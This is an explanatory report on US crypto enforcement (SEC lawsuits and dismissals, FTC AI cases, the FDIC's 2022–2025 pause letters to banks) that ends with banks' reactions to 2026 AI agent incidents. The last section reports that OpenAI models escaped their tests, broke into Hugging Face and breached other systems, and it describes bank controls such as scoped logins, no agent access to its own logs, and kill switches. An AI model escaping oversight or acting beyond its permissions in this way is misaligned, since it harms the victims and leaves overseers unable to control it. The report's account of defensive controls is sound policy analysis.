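SEC crypto cases peaked in the year after FTX failed, which suggests that the failures led to more cases. But the SEC had announced a much larger crypto enforcement unit on 3 May 2022, days before Terra collapsed, so some of the rise would have happened anyway. Cases began to fall before the change of government, but they fell much faster in 2025. Gary Gensler, President Biden's SEC chair, brought five of the 13 cases of 2025 before he left in January. His successor, Paul Atkins, brought the other eight, all of which alleged fraud.

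The count also includes many cases that were not novel. Of the 125 crypto actions the SEC brought under Gensler through the end of 2024, 83 alleged fraud. The disputed cases, in which the SEC accused a firm only of breaking rules such as those on registration, were among the other 42. Under Jay Clayton, whom President Trump appointed in his first term, the SEC brought 70 crypto actions, and 46 percent of them did not allege fraud, compared with 34 percent under Gensler. Appointees of both parties therefore sued unregistered crypto firms before the practice became a partisan issue.

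Penalty totals are a worse guide to enforcement than case counts. Penalties fell 97 percent, from $4.98 billion in 2024 to $142 million in 2025, but one settlement with Terraform and Do Kwon made up $4.55 billion of the 2024 total. Without it, the drop is about two-thirds.

For 2026, the closest substitute is the SEC's total for cases of all kinds in its fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) gives totals of 583 in 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026. Crypto explains only a small part of that decline, since the SEC was bringing fewer cases in general.

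### The dismissals and what remained

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office again, the SEC set up a Crypto Task Force to help develop a regulatory framework. On 27 February it dropped its case against Coinbase, citing that work and saying the decision was not based on any assessment of the merits (SEC, 2025). Coinbase paid no fine and did not have to change its business. The SEC had already asked to pause the Binance case for a similar reason (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

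In its enforcement results for fiscal 2025, published in April 2026, the SEC (2026) listed seven crypto registration cases among those that it said had "identified no direct investor harm" and had misread the securities laws. This was a judgment on the merits, which the agency had avoided making when it dropped its case against Coinbase just over thirteen months earlier. The judgment is debatable because registration rules exist to prevent losses, so the lack of losses at a firm doesn't show that the rules were pointless there.

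The SEC continued to bring fraud cases. In April 2026 it sued a man who had allegedly raised $16 million by selling rights to a future token that he described as insured for up to $1 billion, although no insurance existed. In May it sued a Texan over a $12.3 million scheme that purportedly used AI trading bots. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes both cases, and Morgan Lewis (2026) expects more such cases, especially where members of the public have lost money. But the SEC also dropped a fraud case in March, a 2024 suit against the founder of a crypto social network.

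### The only tool, or rules nobody had written?

Gensler's side argued that the SEC had to work with existing law. Congress had not passed a statute on crypto exchanges, and the SEC could not ignore firms that seemed to be selling securities to millions of people. The agency had published its reasoning in a 2017 report and a 2019 guidance document, and courts had mostly agreed with it. Gurbir Grewal, Gensler's enforcement director, said crypto firms had spent a decade on "verbal gymnastics" to get different rules from everyone else. On this view, firms that disliked the SEC's position could not complain that it had never stated one.

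Critics answer that the SEC had published a test but no instructions for passing it. Gensler said the vast majority of tokens were securities, but Fortune (2024) pointed out that neither the SEC nor Congress had made formal rules for them. Hester Peirce, a Republican SEC commissioner, said the result was that "the bold were punished, and the timid never even tried." Coinbase described its business in a filing with the SEC before going public in 2021, and the SEC sued it over that same business two years later.

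In court, Coinbase turned this complaint into two defences. It argued that the SEC had given no fair notice, and it invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. Failla rejected both defences, according to Fintech and Digital Assets (2024). But in January 2025 William Orrick, the judge in the Kraken case, let Kraken keep its fair-notice defence for trial.

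The critics have a stronger case on exchanges than on companies that sold their own tokens. Companies that raised money from investors by selling tokens had clear warning by 2017 at the latest. Exchanges had less guidance, since two judges in the same court issued conflicting rulings on exchange sales within three weeks of each other.

The SEC could also have written registration rules suited to tokens that are securities, rather than relying on lawsuits. Coinbase formally asked it to do so in 2022. The agency refused, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that it had not properly explained why. The SEC did lack power over tokens that are not securities, such as bitcoin. Only Congress could have filled that gap, and its main attempt, the Clarity Act, failed.

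In at least one case the SEC used a written rule against the kind of failure that had hurt FTX's customers. Investment advisers must keep clients' securities with a qualified custodian, such as a bank. In September 2024 the SEC charged an adviser that had left clients' crypto on trading platforms, including FTX. Advisers could read the requirement in advance, so there was little basis for complaints about unwritten rules in that case.

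### Why a lawsuit is easier to undo than a judgment

A pending lawsuit is easier to drop than a statute or a formal rule is to undo. Congress can repeal a statute only by passing another one, and an agency that wants to withdraw a formal rule generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that a court can review. To end a lawsuit, the agency and the defendant can sign a short agreement and file it with the court, as the SEC and Coinbase did. The commissioners had to approve that deal, but Congress had no vote and the public had no chance to comment.

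An agency needs the court's approval to change a final judgment. The SEC also tried to undo its case against Ripple, and in 2025 the two jointly asked Judge Torres to lift her order against further illegal sales to institutions and to cut the $125 million penalty to $50 million. She refused because, she said, they could not simply agree to ignore a court's finding that Ripple had broken the law. Both sides then dropped their appeals, and the full penalty stood.

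An appeals court can reverse a judgment, and an agency can stop enforcing its terms. Until May 2026, the SEC required defendants who settled to promise not to deny its allegations publicly. It then abolished the policy and said it would not enforce existing promises either, Gibson Dunn reports. Kraken's staking settlement barred it from selling securities through staking, which had little effect once the SEC stopped treating staking as a sale of securities.

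The dismissals may last longer than the policy they ended. The SEC dropped the Coinbase, Binance and Kraken cases "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again. A future chair who shares Gensler's views could sue over new conduct, but not over what the exchanges did up to 2023.

### The Federal Trade Commission and AI

The closest American counterpart for AI is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The ban dates from 1938 and applies to false claims about AI as it does to false claims about any other product. In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Three involved familiar business-opportunity scams, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A fourth company, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a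 human lawyer, and paid $193,000.

The fifth case, against Rytr, was more adventurous. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce many kinds of text, including customer reviews. The FTC argued that the tool gave Rytr's customers the means to deceive other people, not that Rytr had lied to those customers. It alleged that some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and a December 2024 order banned it from offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials. The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

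Ferguson became chairman the next month. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the agency cancelled the Rytr order, the first time it had acted on that instruction, according to Inside Privacy. Ferguson and Mark Meador made the decision alone because the other three seats on the commission were empty, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports.

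The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* sets out the legal reasoning. A supplier can be liable for a customer's deception if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells a product that is deceptive by nature, or knows or should know that the customer will use the product to deceive. The complaint against Rytr met none of these conditions because it did not allege that anyone had published a fake review. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the complaint's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

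The gap in the complaint is good evidence that the original ban was an overreaction, though the cancellation alone doesn't show this. The ban covered every use of the review feature, including honest first drafts by real customers, and the FTC had not shown that any shopper was misled. Still, a tool that produces thousands of detailed reviews is more suspicious than an ordinary writing tool, and better evidence about how customers used it might have justified some restriction.

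The Rytr order was final, but it was easier to undo than the Ripple judgment because the FTC, not a court, had issued it. The law lets the FTC reopen its own orders when the public interest requires it. The FTC normally gives the company notice and 30 days to respond, but it skipped that step because Rytr had agreed to the change.

The FTC kept its orders against companies that had made false claims and continued to bring such cases. In April 2025 it settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when the FTC put the figure at 53 percent. In August it sued Air AI over what it called false promises about software that could replace sales staff. The FTC thus made much the same choice as the SEC after the change of government. Both kept suing over lies and dropped cases that depended on a broader reading of an old law.

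### State attorneys general

Most states ban deceptive business practices, and their attorneys general don't need federal approval to enforce those bans. The Texas attorney general used his state's ban in September 2024 against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for staff at several large hospitals. He alleged that Pieces had advertised an implausibly low error rate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to tell customers how it measured accuracy and what the product's risks were.

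In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, after investigating whether its automated lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also had to test its models and keep written controls over them. The attorney general relied on consumer-protection and fair-lending laws not written with AI in mind.

Chatbots' harm to children then became the main concern. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned leading AI companies in a joint letter that they would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children with their products. In January 2026, Kentucky sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI under its consumer-protection law. States control their own cases, so a new federal administration cannot end them the way one ended the SEC's, though a new state attorney general could drop a pending case.

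### Whether any regulated organisation stopped

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closest to a halt. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system wrongly flagged customers, and staff followed, searched or accused some of them. In December 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. But Rite Aid had already switched the system off in 2020, the year Reuters published an investigation of it, so the ban only extended the halt. The chain closed its last stores in 2025, while the ban was still in force.

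Evolv Technologies sold schools weapons scanners that it promoted as using AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. In 2022, one of its scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The FTC settled with Evolv in November 2024 over its accuracy claims. The settlement gave some school customers the right to cancel their contracts but did not require any school to remove a scanner.

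The Texas settlement likewise left hospitals free to keep using Pieces, and Earnest could keep using automated models under tighter controls. These cases mostly targeted sellers' claims about their products, and a seller that made a false claim usually has to stop making it and sometimes has to pay. Hospitals that learn a product's real error rate may choose to drop it.

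## The pause on crypto in US banks, 2022 to 2025

The SEC's lawsuits did not shut down any large exchange. Bank supervisors came closer to halting crypto services at banks, using 25 confidential letters and no court order or new rule. From 2022 to early 2025, many American banks that had planned to offer them dropped the idea or waited for an answer they never received.

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers national banks, the Federal Reserve covers state-chartered banks that belong to its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers the other state-chartered banks, about 3,000 mostly small institutions. The FDIC also insures customers' deposits at all of them. In a supervisory pause, one of these agencies asks or instructs a bank to stop an activity or not expand it, by letter rather than through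 a published rule.

### How a request became a halt

On 7 April 2022 the FDIC (2022) asked every bank it supervised to notify it before starting any crypto activity, or promptly if the bank had already started. These activities included holding customers' coins, keeping the reserves behind a stablecoin, lending against crypto and helping customers buy and sell it. The FDIC promised feedback "in a timely manner".

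In the FDIC's *Procedures for Reviewing Notifications of Engagement in Crypto-Related Activities* (2022), senior officials told staff that banks were not required to notify the agency of crypto activities. But examiners grade every bank, the grades affect what it pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge, and the agency can act against practices it considers unsafe. Few small banks would therefore defy a supervisor over a side business.

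One bank wrote to the FDIC the day after the April request and received four questions within ten days (FDIC, *Bank's Crypto Activities Inquiry*, 2022). Officials asked for a contract, a description of the services, an account of the bank's anti-money-laundering checks and an explanation of how deposit insurance applied to a pooled account.

Later lists were much longer. The standard list for banks that wanted to let customers trade crypto through an outside firm had 26 items, including board minutes, staff training materials and draft marketing. In November 2022 the FDIC (2022) asked a bank to analyse whether a token was a security under the Howey test.

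The FDIC could ask a bank to pause its crypto activity before or after asking it questions. "We respectfully ask that you pause all crypto asset-related activity," the agency wrote in one early letter quoted by Banking Dive. It added that it would notify all the banks it supervises once it had decided what it expected of them.

A letter that the FDIC (2025) later released shows how long a bank could spend in this process. On 6 May 2021, managers of an unnamed bank met FDIC staff to describe a plan to let customers buy, hold and sell bitcoin in a mobile app. They gave an update in April 2022, sent documents that month and in June, and reported in August that they had begun testing. On 6 October the FDIC sent a new list of requests, and on 21 October its regional director wrote to the bank's board to ask that the bank "refrain from providing this service to its customers" until the review was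 complete. The director set no date for completing the review.

FinReg Foundry's *Document Directory*, an index of the FDIC's released files, probably records how this ended. In October 2023 the same regional office wrote to a bank whose talks had also begun in May 2021, acknowledging that the bank was "no longer involved in virtual currency". The index's summaries need some care, because AI wrote them and people have checked only some. In one summary, a customer buys about $50 million of bitcoin through a service whose transactions came to $92,000.

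### The FDIC's record

The FDIC sent 25 pause letters to 24 institutions between March 2022 and May 2023. In January 2023 it knew of 96 banks under its supervision, about 3 percent of the total, that had crypto business or had expressed interest in it. The number of paused banks is equal to a quarter of the 96. Banking Dive reported a count of 136 banks from the FDIC's inspector general, its internal watchdog. That count covers all banks the FDIC insures, including those that another agency supervises, which is probably why it is higher.

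Most of the 24 banks wanted to let customers buy bitcoin in their mobile banking apps, often through an outside firm, according to Ledger Insights' *FDIC publishes crypto 'pause' letters including USDF consortium*. These projects were small, so banks like these could stop them at almost no cost. The service with $92,000 of transactions had handled 80 trades, some of them tests by bank employees. Another bank told the FDIC that its planned service was meant to keep it competitive, not to earn much.

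The FDIC's inspector general found in *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023) that the FDIC had set no time limit for reviewing what paused banks sent in and had not defined what would end a review. When one bank asked for approval, the FDIC answered that its process did not provide for a formal statement of no objection and that the bank should not proceed until it received feedback. By August 2023, some paused banks had received feedback, some had given up and others were still waiting. The FDIC redacted the number of banks in each group.

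The inspector general also found that the agency had not completed a risk assessment of any crypto activity. The agency had planned in 2021 to publish clear guidance on what banks could do, but in early 2022 it switched to learning from individual cases. So it was asking banks to wait for a judgment that it had no schedule for making.

Sceptics of crypto criticised the pause, as did the industry. The newsletter writer bankregblog admitted a bias against crypto and found it easy to believe that some banks had been doing silly things, but asked whether "ghosting" them was the best way to tell them so (*FDIC IG Report Provides New Details on FDIC's Approach to Crypto*). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that banks rarely have to prove their controls are adequate before they start something new. Examiners normally check the controls once the activity is under way.

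The FDIC accepted the inspector general's recommendations and amended its staff instructions in February 2024, almost two years after the first letter. Under the new version, staff had to tell a bank when its review was complete.

### Did the failures cause the pause?

| Date | What supervisors did | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | OCC requires national banks to give notice of crypto plans | |
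| 11 March 2022 | FDIC sends its first pause letter | |
| 7 April 2022 | FDIC asks all its banks for notice | |
| May 2022 | | Terra collapses |
| July 2022 | | Celsius goes bankrupt |
| August 2022 | Federal Reserve asks its banks for notice | |
| 11 November 2022 | | FTX goes bankrupt |
| 3 January 2023 | All three agencies issue a joint statement on crypto risks | |
| 23 February 2023 | They issue a second, on sudden withdrawals by crypto depositors | |
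| March 2023 | | Silvergate closes down on the 8th, and regulators close Signature on the 12th |
| 5 May 2023 | FDIC sends its last known pause letter | |
| March and April 2025 | Agencies withdraw the notice requests and joint statements | |

The pause began before any of the 2022 failures. National banks had needed to give notice of crypto activities since November 2021, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FDIC Requires Notice of Crypto-Related Activities* (2022). In *Testimony of Paul Grewal* (2025), Coinbase's chief legal officer gave a House subcommittee the numbers and dates of several FDIC letters. Letter 9 is dated 4 May 2022, days before Terra's collapse, and letter 22 is dated 17 October. If the letters were numbered in date order, as all his examples are, at least nine went out before Terra fell. On the same assumption, and counting one dated 21 October, at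 least 23 of the 25 went out before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

A change of leadership explains the start of the pause better than crypto failures do. In February 2022 Martin Gruenberg, a Democrat, became the FDIC's acting chairman after Jelena McWilliams, a Trump appointee, resigned. On 9 February the FDIC's Dallas office advised a bank with bitcoin plans to keep its commitments flexible and prepare an exit strategy, because clearer rules were coming that year. On 11 March the same office asked another bank to pause. No large crypto firm failed between those dates. The crypto market had also grown from about $132 billion in January 2019 to $3 trillion in November 2021, so more banks were asking about it.

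The failures helped to prolong the pause. Eight weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC cited "recent failures of several large crypto-asset companies" to justify continued caution in their *Joint Statement on Crypto-Asset Risks to Banking Organizations* (2023). They said that issuing or holding crypto on a public network for a bank's own account was "highly likely to be inconsistent with safe and sound banking practices". They also objected to banks that concentrated on crypto business. The statement did not ban any of these activities, but it would probably have deterred most bank boards from going ahead.

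The failures also led some banks to reconsider their crypto plans on their own. On 17 November 2022, six days after FTX's bankruptcy, managers of a bank in the Kansas City region told the FDIC that they might abandon a service planned for early 2023. The FDIC decided to hold back a list of questions it had not yet sent them. Another bank's president gave FTX as the reason for dropping crypto in March 2023. According to the directory, letters and emails dated between late November 2022 and mid-February 2023 show that roughly ten banks had cancelled or suspended their plans.

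FTX collapsed while the FDIC was still questioning banks about their crypto plans. The agency had sent many of its long lists of questions between August and early November 2022, with answers due between October and the end of December. One bank in the Dallas region gave notice of its bitcoin plan on 25 February 2022 and received a request to pause two weeks later. The FDIC's questions came more than six months after that, on 26 September, and the bank gave up the plan on 12 December. FTX's collapse may have led the bank to withdraw, but so may the nine months of delay and the FDIC's questions. Two other banks had already stepped back before FTX fell, one in September, citing volatile markets and changing regulation, and one on 21 October.

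Some halts had another cause. In several letters from the summer and autumn of 2023, the FDIC noted that the outside firm running a bank's bitcoin service had ended the contract. The bank then had no bitcoin service to offer, regardless of its supervisor's view.

The FDIC had a sound reason to question banks before they launched crypto services. A crypto company that went bankrupt in 2022 had falsely told customers for more than a year that the FDIC insured their money, and the FDIC sent 11 more warnings about crypto-related claims of FDIC insurance over the following year. A bank that sells bitcoin in the same app as savings accounts risks the same confusion, and its customers would lose out if the outside firm handling the bitcoin failed.

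The pause's length and breadth are harder to defend. To the extent that the failures of Terra and FTX prolonged the pause, it lasted much longer than they justified, since neither required an open-ended review. The FDIC also applied the same treatment to trivial cases. After one bank had exchanged less than $25,000 of crypto for non-fungible tokens (unique digital collectibles), the FDIC asked it to buy no more. The agency was apparently still corresponding with the bank a year later, when the bank promised to sell everything by the end of 2023.

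### Silvergate and Signature

Two banks with many crypto customers closed in March 2023. Silvergate, in California, had become the industry's main bank. After FTX failed, Silvergate's customers withdrew so much money that deposits fell 68 percent in one quarter, and the bank had to sell $5.2 billion of debt securities at a loss of $718 million, Banking Dive reported. It announced on 8 March that it would shut down and repay its depositors in full. Signature, in New York, served property investors and law firms as well as crypto companies. It suffered a run on 10 March, the day Silicon Valley Bank failed, and state regulators closed it two days later.

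Silvergate's losses support the supervisors' worry that crypto depositors could all leave at once. The pause did little to reduce that danger. Most of the letters went to banks with tiny crypto businesses and concerned apps for buying bitcoin, while Signature, which the FDIC supervised, had billions of dollars in deposits from crypto firms. The agencies' statement on sudden withdrawals came two weeks before Silvergate shut.

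The industry interprets the closures differently. Barney Frank, a former congressman who sat on Signature's board, said regulators closed it partly to send a message against crypto. New York's regulator denied this and said the bank's managers had failed to provide reliable data. When the FDIC sold most of Signature, the buyer left out about $4 billion in deposits from crypto customers, which critics treated as further evidence for Frank's claim. Silvergate's former managers have argued in its parent company's bankruptcy that the bank could have survived if regulators had not pressured it to give up crypto.

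### The debanking dispute

Crypto companies accuse the Biden administration's bank supervisors of trying to debank their whole industry, which means having banks close their accounts or refuse to open them. They call the alleged campaign Operation Choke Point 2.0, after an Obama-era effort that restricted banking for payday lenders, gun sellers and others.

Most of the evidence became public because of Coinbase. It requested the pause letters in November 2023, after the inspector general revealed that they existed, and the FDIC refused to release any. History Associates, a research firm working for Coinbase, sued in June 2024. The FDIC's first versions were so heavily blacked out that the judge said it "cannot simply blanket redact everything that is not an article or preposition". The FDIC made 23 letters public on 6 December 2024 (Orrick, 2024) and the other two in January. In February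 2025, under new leadership, the FDIC (2025) released another 175 records, 64 of them about the 24 paused banks and 111 about other institutions.

Grewal told Congress that supervisors had privately pressed banks to cut their ties with crypto firms while publicly denying that they discouraged anyone. He said they often sent their letters to boards of directors instead of the staff who usually deal with examiners, and he thought they did this to frighten the whole industry. Caitlin Long, who runs the crypto-focused Custodia Bank, called the letters "functionally cease and desist letters" because a three-year delay was too long to count as a pause.

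The released letters support a narrower charge. Banking Dive found that the FDIC had discouraged banks from offering crypto products but had not expressly ordered them to stop serving crypto companies. Keely (2025), in *FDIC 'Pause' Letters Focused On Banks' Crypto Activity*, likewise found that the agency had not gone as far as scrutinising traditional services to these companies. The FinReg directory has similar examples. In February and April 2022, FDIC staff told a bank that it did not have to drop its bitcoin-machine customers but did have to look more closely at their large cash deposits.

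The dispute is largely about which accounts count as ordinary. The FDIC's staff instructions excluded a crypto company's own business account, its routine payments and loans not secured by crypto from the notification process. The process did cover accounts holding money that belonged to the company's customers and accounts for a stablecoin's reserves. An exchange can't work without a customer account, because its customers need somewhere to send their dollars. A bank could therefore handle an exchange's payroll without telling the FDIC, but taking in its customers' money would prompt a long series of questions, as happened to a bank that asked about such an account in August 2022.

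The FDIC's last letter went further. In May 2023 a bank gave notice that it intended to hold a stablecoin issuer's reserves, and the FDIC told it not to proceed with "any crypto-asset activity" until supervisors were satisfied. This looks very much like debanking, since a supervisor kept a bank from opening an account for a lawful company. It is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' joint statement four months earlier that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any type of customer.

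One such letter does not prove a campaign, although the written record may understate the pressure. The released files come from one of the three agencies, with the banks' names removed, and they can't capture everything examiners said in person. A bank could also drop crypto customers without an order, to avoid more questions. In December 2025 the OCC reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to several lawful industries, including crypto, between 2020 and 2023. Those were the banks' own policies, and supervisors' attitudes may or may not have prompted them.

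Both main witnesses had something to gain. Coinbase told Congress that it had kept its own banks throughout, and three days before the hearing it had asked the agencies to let banks hire outside firms like Coinbase to hold and trade crypto for them. Travis Hill, the FDIC's acting chairman from January 2025, had criticised the policy for years before he took charge of it. He concluded from the files that "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying", and the directory's long run of cancelled plans supports that conclusion.

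### What banks did when the pause ended

The agencies ended the pause in seven weeks. The OCC withdrew from the joint statements on 7 March 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *FRB Rescinds Previous Guidance Regarding Crypto Activities in the Banking Sector* (2025). On 28 March the FDIC (2025) cancelled its 2022 request for notice and told banks they could start permissible crypto activities without its prior approval. On 24 April the Federal Reserve (2025) cancelled its own request, and it and the FDIC withdrew from the joint statements. Like the SEC's lawsuits, the pause was easy to undo because it had never been a formal rule, and it did not last beyond a change of leadership.

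Two banks stopped crypto services that customers were already using, then restarted them in 2025. U.S. Bank began holding bitcoin for investment managers in 2021, suspended the service in 2022, and resumed it in September 2025. The main obstacle had been SEC accounting guidance that required firms to count customers' crypto as a liability on their own balance sheets, which made custody very expensive for banks. The SEC issued that guidance in March 2022, before Terra collapsed, and withdrew it in January 2025. SoFi, an online bank, closed its crypto trading service in December 2023 and opened a new one in November 2025.

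Larger banks that had stayed cautious followed. PNC started offering bitcoin trading to wealthy clients in December 2025, using Coinbase's systems. From January 2026 Bank of America let its advisers recommend funds that hold bitcoin, and suggested that suitable clients put 1 to 4 percent of their portfolios into crypto. In December 2025 the OCC also conditionally approved five crypto businesses to become national trust banks, which can hold customers' assets but generally do not take ordinary deposits. One was Ripple, whose court case with the SEC had ended months before.

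These returns show that banks were still interested in crypto after the pause, but they don't show that the 24 paused banks came back. The FDIC removed those banks' names from the files, so outsiders can't easily check. Small banks that lost an outside provider or cancelled a contract would have to start again, and big banks now offer the services that the small banks had hoped would keep them competitive.

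### Users whom nobody could pause

Households are a useful comparison with banks because no supervisor could ask them to stop using crypto. Each autumn the Federal Reserve surveys American adults about their finances and asks whether they have bought, held or used cryptocurrency in the past year.

| Survey year | Adults who held or used crypto |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 percent |
| 2022 | 10 percent |
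| 2023 | 7 percent |
| 2024 | 8 percent |

The 2022 survey took place in October, after Terra and Celsius collapsed but just before FTX did, so the largest drop came in the year after FTX's collapse. By 2023 the share had fallen by about two-fifths from its 2021 level. It rose by only one percentage point in 2024, even though bitcoin's price had roughly doubled since the previous survey.

Other surveys give higher figures because they count anyone who has ever bought crypto. The White House used 16 percent in September 2022, and the inspector general's figure of 52 million Americans is about one adult in five. Neither figure can show people leaving the market, since someone who sold everything after FTX collapsed is still counted.

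The fall in household crypto use suggests that public failures can put off many users without a regulator's order, although falling prices probably contributed and most people who had used crypto in 2021 did not stop. Banks under the FDIC's pause retreated much further. The comparison is imperfect, because a household can buy $50 of bitcoin on a phone while a bank needs contracts, controls and its board's approval. Still, the difference makes it likely that supervisors, not just the failures, kept most interested banks out until 2025.

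Other investors found a way to invest in bitcoin without going through a bank. On 10 January 2024, fourteen months after FTX's bankruptcy, the SEC approved the first American exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin directly. Investors can buy shares in these funds through an ordinary brokerage account, and a custodian hired by the fund holds the coins. The SEC had rejected similar funds for years, but in August 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that it had not justified treating them differently from the bitcoin futures funds it already allowed. Gensler cast the deciding vote for approval and stressed that the SEC was not endorsing bitcoin.

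The household figures for 2023 fit Fang's forecast that FTX's collapse would drive investors away, but large financial firms such as BlackRock and Fidelity were selling bitcoin funds to the public within weeks of the end of that year. Investors put about $35 billion more into the funds than they took out during 2024. The FDIC's request that banks give notice of crypto plans stayed in force for fourteen months after the funds went on sale.

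## Banks and their supervisors after the AI incidents of 2026

Banks had restricted their staff's use of an AI product once before, in 2023. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and JPMorgan Chase restricted employees' use of it the following February. By the end of that month, Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo had restricted it too.

The banks' main worry was confidentiality. Anything an employee typed into the public version of ChatGPT, such as a client's merger plan, went to OpenAI, which could use it to train later models. Banks also have to keep records of business communications. In September 2022 American regulators had fined a group of large banks and brokers about $1.8 billion for letting staff do business on messaging apps that the firms weren't recording, and a chatbot in a web browser raised much the same problem.

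JPMorgan's restriction on ChatGPT lasted for months, so it was a halt for employees who had been using the tool at work. No public AI failure had prompted it. News reports at the time said that the bank was applying its normal controls on outside software and was not reacting to any particular incident.

### What banks gave their staff instead

Banks then replaced the public chatbot with tools they controlled. In September 2023, Morgan Stanley gave its roughly 16,000 financial advisers an assistant built with OpenAI. Three of the banks that had restricted ChatGPT followed on a larger scale.

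| Bank | Tool | Employees with access |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | LLM Suite, a portal to outside companies' models, from summer 2024 | About 60,000 at first, 250,000 by September 2025 |
| Citigroup | Assistants for searching and summarising documents, from December 2024 | 140,000 in eight countries |
| Goldman Sachs | GS AI Assistant | 10,000 at first, the whole firm (about 46,000) from June 2025 |

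JPMorgan's staff waited about a year and a half for LLM Suite. By September 2025, roughly four in five had access to it, and about half of those used it every day.

According to Polygraf AI's *How Banks Are Securing Employee AI*, banks moved away from bans on AI when they noticed that employees wanted it badly enough to get around the bans, which left the banks unable to see what their staff were doing. Polygraf sells software for controlling employees' use of AI, so it gains from this argument, but it also gives a simpler reason. The new tools came with contracts that stopped AI companies from training on what employees typed. Once that dealt with the confidentiality problem, banks had little reason to keep staff away from chatbots.

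### The incidents of 2026

The models that escaped OpenAI's tests and broke into Hugging Face also gained access to systems at OpenAI itself and at other organisations. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. On 29 July Reuters reported that, according to an executive, an OpenAI agent had compromised a customer of a second technology firm. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune.

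Banks had not been among the victims by late November, according to The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which retells a Reuters investigation. They still had reason to worry, because all the major US banks were using their own agents in areas such as wealth management and payments, and OpenAI's safeguards had failed even though the company was deliberately testing its models.

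People had also used AI to attack banks, and a bank can't protect itself from that by giving up its own agents. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms* (Crosman, 2026) argued that banks needed to defend themselves as agents became faster and better at working together.

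### Tighter limits on banks' own agents

After the Hugging Face break-in, several large and mid-sized US banks set up internal teams to study how the models had got around their restrictions and whether the banks had similar weaknesses. The measures that followed resemble the rules for new employees with access to money.

Under the new limits, a bank gives an agent that processes loan applications its own login, which opens only the systems the job requires. The agent can work only for a limited time and on a limited amount of work, to contain the damage from a fault. It has no access to passwords or to the records of what it has done, so it can't alter the evidence of a mistake. Banks are also trying to detect agents that start using an employee's login, and they are keeping test systems separate from the ones that run the bank.

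Some of these controls existed before July, and banks tested or extended them afterwards. The reports don't name the banks and rely on a handful of anonymous sources, with only one or two for some details. They are good evidence that several banks acted, but not of how many did or how thoroughly.

Banks are also reviewing their "kill switches", controls that disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it has started. Their managers had known before the incidents that these controls were weak. For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 people who work at US banks in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. The survey took place in the first half of 2026 and covered banks ranging from community banks with under $1 billion in assets to institutions with more than $50 billion. Kill switches came up in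 34 percent of the answers, and reporting AI failures to regulators in 38 percent.

The trade newspaper American Banker added the two figures together for its headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The headline is too strong, because even a bank's weakest controls may still exist. But American Banker also reports that more than a third of the bankers could not say with confidence that they had kill switches for their AI models, which is worrying enough.

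A kill switch is useful only if the bank can manage without the agent, so banks are testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Small banks could drop their bitcoin apps in 2022 with little disruption, but a bank that switches off an agent screening payments for fraud needs people or other software to take over the same day. The backup plans make a short shutdown more practical, and they show that banks expect to switch the agents back on.

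### One source's "chilling effect"

One of Reuters' sources did describe something closer to a halt, saying the Hugging Face incident had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest AI models.

The source gave no example of a halt, such as a bank shelving a new model planned for August until the following year. The consequence Reuters reports is tighter limits on what internal agents may do. A bank can also be slow to adopt a new model while still using last year's. Supervisors' questions and the ordinary time needed to test a new model could have caused such a delay.

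Banks were cautious about agents before the incidents, so some of the restraint that looks like a reaction to Hugging Face probably began earlier. *How to unchain your agent*, by Evident, a firm that tracks AI in banking, argued that banks would have to keep agents to limited, low-risk tasks until they had a better framework for understanding how agents change risk.

### Blocking customers' agents

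Banks were much stricter with agents that were not their own. By late October, JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had restricted or blocked AI agents that customers bring from other companies, according to *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026).

Some AI agents log in to a customer's account and can make payments there. Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay the electricity bill, and the agent also sends $2,000 to a stranger. The bank sees two payments from the same login and has no reliable way to know that the customer wanted only one of them. It then has to decide who bears the loss. Reports of agents getting into customers' accounts without permission had already raised this issue.

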